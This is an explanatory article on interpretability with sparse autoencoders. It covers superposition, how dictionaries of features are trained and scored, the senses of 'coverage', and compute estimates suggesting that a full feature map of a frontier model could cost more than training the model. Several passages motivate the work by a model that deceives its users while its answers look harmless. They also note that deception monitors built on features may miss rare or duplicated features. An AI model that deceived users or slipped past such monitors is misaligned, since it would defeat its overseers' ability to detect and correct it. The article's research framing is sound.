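# The cost of mapping a whole frontier model's features, and what partial maps leave out

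## Features, dictionaries and what it means to cover a model

Feature-based interpretability is a family of methods for studying neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. Researchers break a network's internal activity into parts that a person can name, such as "text in French" or "an error in computer code". These parts are called features, and a labelled list of them is a feature map. A full map aims to include every feature in the model, while a partial map includes only some. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because a developer who could see which features were active might notice that a model was deceiving its users even when its answers looked harmless. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a full map may take more computing than training the model did, and researchers disagree about how to respond.

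### Inside a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives the sizes for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 36,000 of these activations, or about 147 million unlabeled numbers.

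A typical layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. The MLP contains the neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets any negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that because that small non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, training is more likely to line features up with individual neurons. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, because one could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have exactly the same model. The 17th number in the list therefore has no particular meaning, and researchers have to look for directions, which are fixed proportions among all the numbers.

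### From neurons to dictionaries

The obvious first approach, mapping a model neuron by neuron, soon runs into trouble because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

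The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere, and when one is active, the others look slightly active too. If each feature is rarely active, though, few are active together, and the network can tolerate the interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

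Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks storing five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what generalises to real networks. If the account does carry over, rarity makes features share dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws that conclusion and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

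Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition so that its neurons could be read directly, but came to think the approach unworkable for language models. Their argument considers a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is present but must choose among three equally likely tokens otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the model must always choose between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

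So researchers left the model unchanged and looked for the directions afterwards. If an activation is a sum of a few entries from a long list, finding that list is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. It requires recovering thousands of unknown strengths from a much shorter vector, which is possible only by assuming that nearly all of them are zero. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* both applied the idea to language models.

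### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In slightly simplified notation, their encoder computes the strength of feature *i* in activation **x** as

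$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

and their decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$L = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

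The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

In a small invented example, the activation is three numbers, **x** = (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary has five directions, each of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder weights equal the directions, every encoder bias *b*ᵢ is −1, and the decoder bias is zero.

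| Feature | Direction | Match with **x** | Strength after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0) | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |

Two of the five features are active. If feature 3 stands for cities and feature 4 for French, we can describe the activation as strongly French and a little about a city. The decoder adds 1 × (0, 0, 1) to 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets (2.4, 3.2, 1). The reconstruction error is the remainder, (0.6, 0.8, 1), which has a squared length of 2. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5.

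All of the error here comes from the bias, which lowered the true strengths of 2 and 5 to 1 and 4. Real SAEs with an L1 penalty have a similar fault, called shrinkage, which newer designs are meant to avoid. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the bias, a TopK SAE with *K* = 2 or a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1 would rebuild (3, 4, 2) exactly.

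If we delete feature 4 from the dictionary, the encoder detects only the city, the rebuilt activation is (0, 0, 1), and the error grows to (3, 4, 1). The model still represents French, but French is now unlabeled because it falls in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

### How researchers measure a dictionary

Width is the number of directions in a dictionary. The example has five, and the largest dictionary for Sonnet has 33,554,432. About 65% of the features in that largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones. The number of features active per token, often written L0, averaged fewer than 300 in the Sonnet dictionaries.

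Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. It is one minus the ratio of the two average squared errors. If the average activation in the example is zero, the score is 1 − 2/29, or 93%. The Sonnet dictionaries reached at least 65%. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2* that this kind of measure doesn't capture how the error affects the model's output, which a small error in the wrong place could change a lot.

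Loss recovered measures how much of the model's performance is preserved when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the output of the part being studied. The researcher runs the model three times: unchanged, with that part's output set to zero, and with the reconstruction in its place. Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the unchanged run and 4.0 in the zeroed run. If the loss with the reconstruction is 3.21, the SAE has recovered 79% of the difference. The 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely scored 79%, and an extreme run with 32 times as many features reached 94.5%.

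These percentages are easy to overrate. Bricken and colleagues themselves expect each further point of recovered loss to take more features than the last. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

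Two methods related to the SAE come up often. A transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, the features at one layer also help predict the outputs of all later MLPs. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for the activations of several layers, which helps when a feature spans several layers.

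Training yields unnamed directions, whatever the dictionary's design. There can be thousands or millions of them, so researchers label them automatically. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, give them to a language model and ask for a short description of what the passages share. To test the description, McDougall and colleagues give it to a model along with a shuffled set of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature. A good score means that the label can be used to tell which passages in the set activate the feature. It is weaker evidence that the feature responds whenever its concept appears, which a deception monitor would need it to do. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure.

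### Five senses of coverage

Coverage is the share of something that a map accounts for, and writers on the subject use the word for shares of at least five different things.

Most people perhaps take coverage to mean coverage of concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested this by giving Sonnet a phrase that names a concept, taking the five most active features and checking whether any of their labels referred specifically to that concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance was even when the concept appeared about once for every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live features, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features for an even chance. A combination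 of features can still represent a concept that lacks its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

Layers are easier to count than features. Templeton and colleagues mapped one layer, in the middle of the model. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced "full coverage at scale" for its open Gemma 3 models, it meant tools for every layer of every model size up to 27 billion parameters. This describes where in the network the tools apply, but gives little indication of how many concepts the dictionaries hold at each place.

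What a map covers also depends on the data used to train its dictionary. The training text for the Sonnet dictionaries contained no images and no conversations in the format that Sonnet's users see. Some features carried over to other inputs anyway. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, activated on pictures of the bridge. Others may not carry over, including some that matter for safety work. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them.

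Coverage can also mean the share of the model's computation that the dictionary reconstructs. The usual proxies for this share are explained variance and loss recovered, but both describe activations, which are the results of computation, and don't show how the weights produced them.

The last measure is the share of features with a tested label, which training a dictionary does not raise. For their main comparison with neurons, Templeton and colleagues had a model explain and score 100 randomly chosen features, a sensible sample for judging typical quality but a tiny part of a dictionary with millions. They list exploring so many features as an open problem.

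A map can do well on one of these counts and badly on another, as a comparison of three releases shows.

| Source | Layers | Width of each dictionary | Training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | One, in the middle | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Text, without chats or images |
| *Qwen-Scope* | All, in seven models | 32K to 128K | Pretraining data |
| McDougall and colleagues | All, in five model sizes | 16K and 256K; up to 1 million at four layers | Pretraining text, plus chats for the chat models |

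*Qwen-Scope* covers every layer, while the Sonnet map covers only one, but the Sonnet map probably covers more concepts. By the frequency rule, a concept that appears once in a million tokens should have its own feature in the widest Sonnet dictionary, which has 12 million live features. It most likely has none in a Qwen dictionary of 128K features, where the break-even point would be near one appearance in 130,000 tokens. The rule comes from Sonnet alone, so applying it to Qwen is an extrapolation, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison should hold even if the estimate is well off.

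### Positions on the full map

Nobody in this debate claims to have a full map of a frontier model, either in the sense of covering its concepts or in most other senses. Pessimists think a full map is infeasible, and Templeton and colleagues judged that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Others see an engineering problem that more efficient training and labelling will solve. A third camp would settle for a targeted map, because a safety question usually concerns a small set of concepts and a dictionary of those may be enough. Some researchers doubt that a map is needed at all, since one can train a probe (a small classifier that looks for one concept chosen beforehand) directly on the activations. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the team behind that suite has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs. Still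 others return to the network's own parts as a map that takes fewer resources to build, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports them with its claim that many transcoder features are effectively neurons.

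## Why a full feature map may cost more than the model itself

The claim that a full map would cost more than the model comes from a list of limitations near the end of the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they had mapped. They called the cost of finding the rest, in every layer, untenable, and said the field needed much more efficient algorithms. They gave no calculation and did not disclose Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't check the claim for that model, but they can estimate the cost for a model of known size. That cost depends mostly on how many features the map has to hold and how much text it takes to learn them.

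### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

The rule that a dictionary needs about *N* live features to include a concept that appears once every *N* tokens comes from a test of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Templeton and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data and checked whether each of their three dictionaries had a feature for it.

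Counting only live features, the three dictionaries differed less in size than their widths suggest. About 2% of the features in the narrowest were dead and 35% in the middle one, leaving about 1 million and 2.7 million live features, compared with 12 million in the widest. The rule held across this twelvefold range, which gives some support for extending it to a billion features, although that is a much larger increase.

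Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule reflects Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the *n*th most frequent item in a population is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. Under this law, a list ten times as long includes concepts ten times as rare, and there is no obvious stopping point. For example, the widest dictionary missed many of London's boroughs, and Sonnet could also name tens of streets in many areas of the city. Most of those streets are presumably rarer in text than the boroughs, so a dictionary just wide enough for every borough would probably still miss most of the streets.

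A wider dictionary also needs more text. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times before an SAE learns a feature for it, the text needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so reaching concepts ten times as rare takes about 100 times as much compute. This is the strongest part of the pessimists' case, because even a large constant-factor cut in training compute would extend the map only to slightly rarer concepts.

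### A worked bill

A hypothetical model has a residual stream of 10,000 numbers, 100 layers and 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses on each token), and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations (single additions or multiplications) per active parameter per token, with two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust its weights. Training this model therefore took 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

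The first part of the compute goes to collecting activations. This only requires running the model, at about two operations per parameter per token, and one run produces the activations of every layer. For 10 billion tokens, this takes 2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.02% of the compute used to train the model.

Training the dictionaries costs far more. An SAE's encoder has one weight for every pair of a number in the activation and a feature in the dictionary, and its decoder has just as many. Each training step involves six multiplications by matrices of this size, two to rebuild the activation and four to adjust the weights. Each of the six takes two operations per weight, so the cost over all layers is

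$$C = 12 \, d \, n \, L \, T$$

where *d* is the width of the residual stream, *n* the width of each dictionary, *L* the number of layers and *T* the number of tokens. With 34 million features in each layer and 10 billion tokens, the result is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 45% of what the model's training took. Per token, the dictionaries are almost 700 times as expensive to train as the model was. The map comes out cheaper only because its training uses 1,500 times less text.

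With this amount of text, mapping 75 million features per layer takes as much compute as training the model. Mapping a billion features per layer takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times the compute used for training.

The last item is labelling, and the compute it takes depends on how much text the labelling model reads for each feature. If a model as large as the one under study reads 5,000 tokens to write and test each label, labelling takes 10¹⁵ operations per feature. That assumption is only a guess, and a labelling model a tenth of the size would need a tenth of the compute, but labelling could take as much compute as training.

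| Operations needed | 34 million features per layer | 1 billion features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Training dictionaries | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Labelling | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Total, compared with training the model | 0.8 times | 24 times |

The figures in the right-hand column are too low because they are based on 10 billion tokens for both maps. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear only about ten times in that text. The smaller map has about 300 tokens of text per feature, and keeping that ratio for a billion features would take about 300 billion tokens. Training the dictionaries would then take about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 400 times as many as training the model.

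### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4

That last figure relies on the assumption that text must grow in proportion to width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured the growth instead in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. At OpenAI, they trained TopK SAEs of different widths on GPT-4 and related models, and recorded how many tokens it took before the error stopped falling. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as *n*^0.65, so doubling the width took about 57% more text. By this rule, a billion features would need about 90 billion tokens in the worked example, and training the dictionaries would take about 120 times as much compute as training the model, rather than 400 times.

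The gentler rule can't hold at every width. A TopK SAE uses only *K* features on each token, so if the training text grows more slowly than the dictionary, the average feature is active on fewer and fewer tokens. Gao and colleagues say the trend must eventually break for this reason. They also measured when the average error stopped falling, and common features probably dominate that average. An SAE could therefore seem fully trained before it has learned the rare features that justify its width.

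Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary had 16 million features, covered one layer about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, compared with 65% in the widest Sonnet dictionary. But they did not have enough compute to train it until the error stopped improving.

They also fitted a formula for the error that remains after full training. With 128 features active per token, it simplifies to

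$$E(n) \approx 2.14 \, n^{-0.22} + 0.177$$

where *E* is the share of the variance in GPT-4's activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The formula gives 28% for a million features, 23% for 16 million and 20% for a billion. Applying it to a billion features is an extrapolation, but it suggests that making the dictionary 60 times as wide would reduce the error by only about three percentage points. However wide the dictionary, the error stays above 17.7%. Gao and colleagues did not expect this floor at first. Their best guess is that some of what is in an activation has little or no structure, in which case adding features would never capture it efficiently. That would make the error a poor measure of what the extra features are worth, since a feature for a rare concept could be valuable to a safety researcher and still barely change the average.

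Larger models make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues found that, among models related to GPT-4, larger ones needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. A developer who could barely afford a full map of one model might not be able to afford a full map of its successor, though the successor would also have a larger training budget.

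Labelling features was also difficult. An earlier automated test scored labels mostly on whether they covered the text on which a feature is active, and did much less to penalise overly broad ones. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every use of "stop" scored well. Catching such mistakes requires checking that the feature is active wherever its label applies, which Gao and colleagues found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. They used a cheaper method that describes features as short patterns of words, although it captures only very simple features. Overly broad labels become a more serious problem as dictionaries get wider and their features more specific, so a wider map needs more labels and probably a more careful test of each one.

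OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of this work, said that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. It did not specify whether this meant each layer or the whole model. The whole-model reading requires less compute. Under that reading, a trillion features spread over the 100 layers of the invented model would be 10 billion per layer. Training a dictionary of that size for every layer, even on only 10 billion tokens of text, would take about 130 times as much compute as training the model.

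### What the formula leaves out

The factor of 12 in the formula counts every feature as active on every token, but almost all of them are zero. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros in five of the six multiplications. The encoder still has to compute every feature's strength to find which are active, so the saving can't exceed a factor of six. With the full saving, the billion-feature map on 10 billion tokens takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, still about twice as many as training the model. Other savings are possible, and the next section covers them.

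The formula also counts each layer separately, although the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next and many features appear in several layers. McDougall and colleagues found this repetition when they combined SAEs from several layers of Gemma 3 into one larger dictionary. In their first attempt, they kept selecting features from different layers that represented nearly the same concept. A shared dictionary avoids duplicating features, but its decoder has to connect every pair of layers. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the compute unless the software skips zero activations.

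The formula also leaves out some of the compute and hardware that a full map needs. A developer usually trains more than one version of each dictionary, because nobody knows in advance how many features should be active per token. Many suites also have separate dictionaries for the outputs of attention and of the MLP, which roughly triples the number of dictionaries per layer. Developers also have to store the weights. With 34 million features per layer, the invented model's dictionaries contain 68 trillion weights, compared with the model's own 100 billion active parameters. No single chip could hold even one of these dictionaries, so developers have to split each one across many chips. Gao and colleagues split their 16-million-feature SAE 512 ways, and reported that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

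### What researchers have paid so far

The formula can be tested against the reported compute for *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's first open suite of SAEs. The team trained more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, and used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE. They put the compute at over 20% of what GPT-3's training took. For the widths and token counts they list, the formula gives a total of about 1.2 × 10²² operations for training every SAE once. They released most SAEs in several versions, making over 2,000 in total, or about five times as many. Including these versions raises the estimate to about 6 × 10²² operations, close to a fifth of the 3.1 × 10²³ that GPT-3 took. The match is probably a little lucky, since the estimate leaves out any trial runs, but the formula seems to give the right order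 of magnitude.

Google DeepMind (2024) also estimated that the suite took about 15% as much compute to train as Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers, which has 9 billion parameters. Together, the two comparisons imply that Gemma 2 9B took about 4 × 10²³ operations to train. Most of its layers have dictionaries of only 16,000 and 131,000 features in the suite, and just three have a dictionary of a million. According to the formula, it would have taken almost 5 × 10²³ operations to train a dictionary of 34 million features on the residual stream of each of the 42 layers, with each trained on 8 billion tokens. So even for a small model, a map as wide as Sonnet's at every layer takes about as much compute as training the model, and Sonnet's map was far from complete.

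For narrow dictionaries on small models, collecting activations takes a larger share of the compute than in the worked example. Running Gemma 2 9B takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, about three times as many as training one 131,000-feature dictionary on the activations. Lieberum and colleagues therefore stored the activations on disk and reused them. They found that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. The activations took up about 20 pebibytes, or 23 million gigabytes. Training each SAE on the 9B model also required reading over a gibibyte per second from disk to avoid delays.

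*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar suite for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The suite has 256 dictionaries, two at each of four places in each of the model's 32 layers. One of each pair has 32,000 features and the other has 128,000, for a total of about 21 million. By the formula, training all the dictionaries takes about 20 times as much compute per token as training Llama did, so this suite too was feasible only because SAEs train on much less text than models do.

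Later suites have grown mainly by covering more models. Google DeepMind said that Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, was to its knowledge the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Its widest dictionaries are no wider than those in the first Gemma Scope.

The most recent of these projects had a much smaller budget. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues released dictionaries, trained on 14 GPUs, for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). The dictionaries cover every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one, and the researchers described full suites for large models as still highly resource-intensive. The millions in the title are the total across many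 small dictionaries. Each dictionary for the smallest model has 16,000 or 65,000 features, and dictionaries for different layers probably repeat many of the same concepts. Wider dictionaries were not always better. On the outputs of attention layers, those with 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. The researchers suggest that the wider dictionaries may split stable features into smaller, less consistent pieces.

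| Source | Model | Widest dictionary | Layers with that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | One |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | One |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 1 million | Three per model |
| He, Shu and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | All 32 |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3 (five sizes) | 1 million | Four per model |
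| He, Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | 65,000 | All |

All the dictionaries in the table from 2025 and 2026 are narrower than the two from 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. This is weak evidence about how wide a dictionary can be, because most of the newer releases were meant for outside researchers with limited hardware, and AI companies may have wider dictionaries that they haven't described. Still, published work has moved toward covering more layers and models, and a full map would also need much wider dictionaries.

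### Whether parameter count limits the bill

One reply to the pessimists is that a model can't have an unlimited number of features. Everything a model has learned is in its parameters, which can hold only a finite amount of information. Each feature uses up some of it, because some weights have to detect the feature and others have to act on it. Superposition lets features share weights, but it doesn't create more room for information. If each feature takes at least as much information as one parameter can hold, the invented model has at most about 100 billion features. (Many frontier models use only some of their parameters on each token. For them, the limit depends on the total number of parameters, which can be much higher than the active number.)

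The reply is right that the cost is finite, but the limit is too high for a full map to be affordable. If each of the 100 billion features appears in only one layer, each layer has a billion on average. At that number, shown in the right-hand column of the worked bill, training the dictionaries costs 13 times as much as training the model.

How much the limit helps depends on how many parameters a feature takes. On 10 billion tokens, training the dictionaries takes as much compute as training the model when there are 7.5 billion features across all layers, or one for every 13 parameters. If a feature takes more than 13 parameters, making the map takes less compute than training the model. This assumes that each feature appears in only one layer. If the average feature appeared in 50 layers and each layer had its own dictionary, the map would list it 50 times, and the break-even point would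 be about 670 parameters per feature.

It's hard to say which side of that line real models are on. A direction in the invented model's residual stream consists of 10,000 numbers. If the model needed 10,000 weights of its own for every feature, it could have at most 10 million features, and mapping them all would take little compute even with the repetition. But if superposition is as common as most researchers in this field believe, features share weights extensively, and each one could need far fewer weights of its own.

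The limit on features also doesn't reduce the amount of text an SAE needs. Suppose the model learned a concept from 15 mentions in its 15 trillion tokens of training text. A random sample of 10 billion tokens would have only about a 1% chance of containing at least one of them. The SAE can't learn a feature for the concept from text that never mentions it, so its developer would have to use far more text or know in advance which concepts to look for.

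Researchers might not notice when an SAE had found all of a model's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but would reveal no structure. A falling error therefore does not prove that an SAE is still finding the model's own features. Templeton and colleagues said that they had no estimate of the total number of features and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. Researchers could get some evidence by training very wide SAEs on a toy model with a known number of features, and checking whether the error behaves differently once the SAE has more features than the toy model.

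## Making the full map cheaper to train and label

Optimists argue that the cost is a product of a few terms, and that engineers already know how to reduce most of them, because similar methods have made language models cheaper to train. About two thirds of the features in the widest Sonnet dictionary were dead, so most of the compute was wasted on features that never became active. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the dead share reaches 90% in wide dictionaries if developers do nothing to prevent it. The survey attributes the 7% dead share in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary to two changes. OpenAI started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones leave out.

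If 7% of a dictionary's features were dead, a developer could get Sonnet's 12 million live features from a dictionary of 13 million rather than 34 million, using about 60% less compute. The worked estimate already assumes that every feature is live, so reducing dead features keeps the total from rising above the estimate but doesn't lower the estimate itself. The survey cautions that a live feature isn't necessarily one of the model's own.

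### Fewer bits per number

Computers usually store a number in 32 bits, which is called full precision. Using fewer bits saves memory and time but rounds the number more coarsely. For each weight in an SAE, Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores a running average of recent gradients (which show how changing the weight would affect the loss) and another of their squares. At full precision, the weight takes 4 bytes and these two averages, called the optimizer state, take 8.

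In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire of the interpretability company Goodfire tested eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the multiplications in 8 bits made almost no difference to quality, and storing the optimizer state in 16 bits did little harm. Storing the optimizer state in 8 bits caused problems that weren't visible at first.

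The standard check was a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, each testing whether a few SAE features are enough to detect some concept. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier. Dictionaries with 8-bit state scored 0.0027 lower than full-precision ones on Gemma and 0.0015 lower on Qwen. Retraining a full-precision dictionary with a different random seed could change the score by more than these differences, so the saving did not appear to reduce quality.

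A second check used tokens that chanind-goodfire had deliberately left out of training, including the first token of each text. Models produce unusually large activations there, about 14 times the ordinary size in Gemma. On those tokens, the 8-bit dictionaries had 23 times the reconstruction error of the full-precision ones. The benchmark didn't show this because it averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, and those with large activations make up a fraction of a percent. The training loss didn't show it either, since these tokens weren't in the training data.

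Rounding the averages probably causes part of the problem. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, and a running average changes by a tiny amount at each step. If the average is 100, the next value the computer can store is 101, and each step should add 0.1, then rounding to the nearest value gives 100 every time and the average never moves. Stochastic rounding instead rounds up to 101 one time in ten, so the expected increase is the correct 0.1. In the experiments, it cut the error on Gemma's large activations from 23 times the full-precision level to 2.1 times, with no extra memory and about 1.6% more time.

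Stochastic rounding made the problem worse in one SAE design, which learns a threshold for each feature. With 8-bit state, about 70 features were active per token, compared with 17 at full precision. Stochastic rounding raised this to 86. Measurements from a single shorter run suggest that rounding was erasing most of the changes to the thresholds. Keeping full-precision averages only for the thresholds mostly solved the problem.

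How much this matters for coverage depends on whether rare concepts behave like rare large activations. Nobody has shown that they do, and there is some evidence that they don't. One group of held-out tokens had smaller activations than usual, and every combination of precisions reconstructed it about as well as full precision did. Dictionary width may be a bigger problem than precision. Even at full precision, error on tokens with large activations rose from about 3 to 17 times the error on ordinary tokens when the dictionary became four times as wide. A full map would need a far wider dictionary than that.

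8-bit state saves a lot of memory. Together with a method that recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them, it allowed a dictionary of 1,048,576 features, which didn't fit at full precision, to train on a single H100, a common data-center GPU. But the test lasted only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens, which is less than one token per feature. The widest dictionary whose quality chanind-goodfire measured had 524,288 features, so the million-feature run is evidence only that a dictionary of that size can train, not that it would be any good.

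Still, training is encouragingly fast. At about 0.8 seconds per 4,096-token step, one GPU would take about 23 days to train on 10 billion tokens. For the invented frontier model, with 34 million features per layer, the weights and optimizer state of one dictionary would shrink from about 8.2 terabytes to 2.7. They would fit in the memory of roughly 34 H100s instead of 102, not counting what else the GPUs must hold during training.

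Training the map in low precision makes each operation faster, by about 1.4 times in a test with 262,144 features, but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Developers can also train the language model in low precision, so the map's cost relative to the model's may change little.

### Computing only part of the dictionary

Even with OpenAI's software for skipping zeros, the SAE's encoder still checks every feature on every token. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with mixture of experts, a technique borrowed from language models. It divides the dictionary into many smaller SAEs, called experts, and trains a small router to send each activation to just one of them. With *N* experts, the computation per token falls by a factor of about *N*. An SAE with a billion features split among 64 experts would check only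 about 16 million of them on each token.

On one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more features to do it. With the same number of features, they were slightly worse, although the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

Switch SAEs duplicate some features because features don't divide cleanly among experts. A feature for French can be active in a recipe or in a contract, so if one expert handles cooking and another handles law, both need their own copy. Mudide and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in ordinary SAEs, but 5 to 10% of features in Switch SAEs were near-duplicates. Duplicates waste space and could also cause trouble in safety work, since someone who monitors one copy of a deception feature may not know about the others.

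The losses also depend on which part of the model the dictionary covers. Loss recovered fell only from 99.1% to 98.9% on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but from 89% to 70% on the MLP output of an early GPT-2 layer. A map that includes attention and MLP outputs would therefore lose more than a map of the residual stream alone.

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) later reported a less favorable result on the same GPT-2 layer. A Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 features each did no better than an ordinary TopK SAE with 768 features in total, which takes about as much compute. The size of the experts may explain the disagreement. In the first study's matched-compute comparison, each expert had 24,576 features. An expert with 768 has only as many features as a GPT-2 activation has entries, which is too few for a good dictionary.

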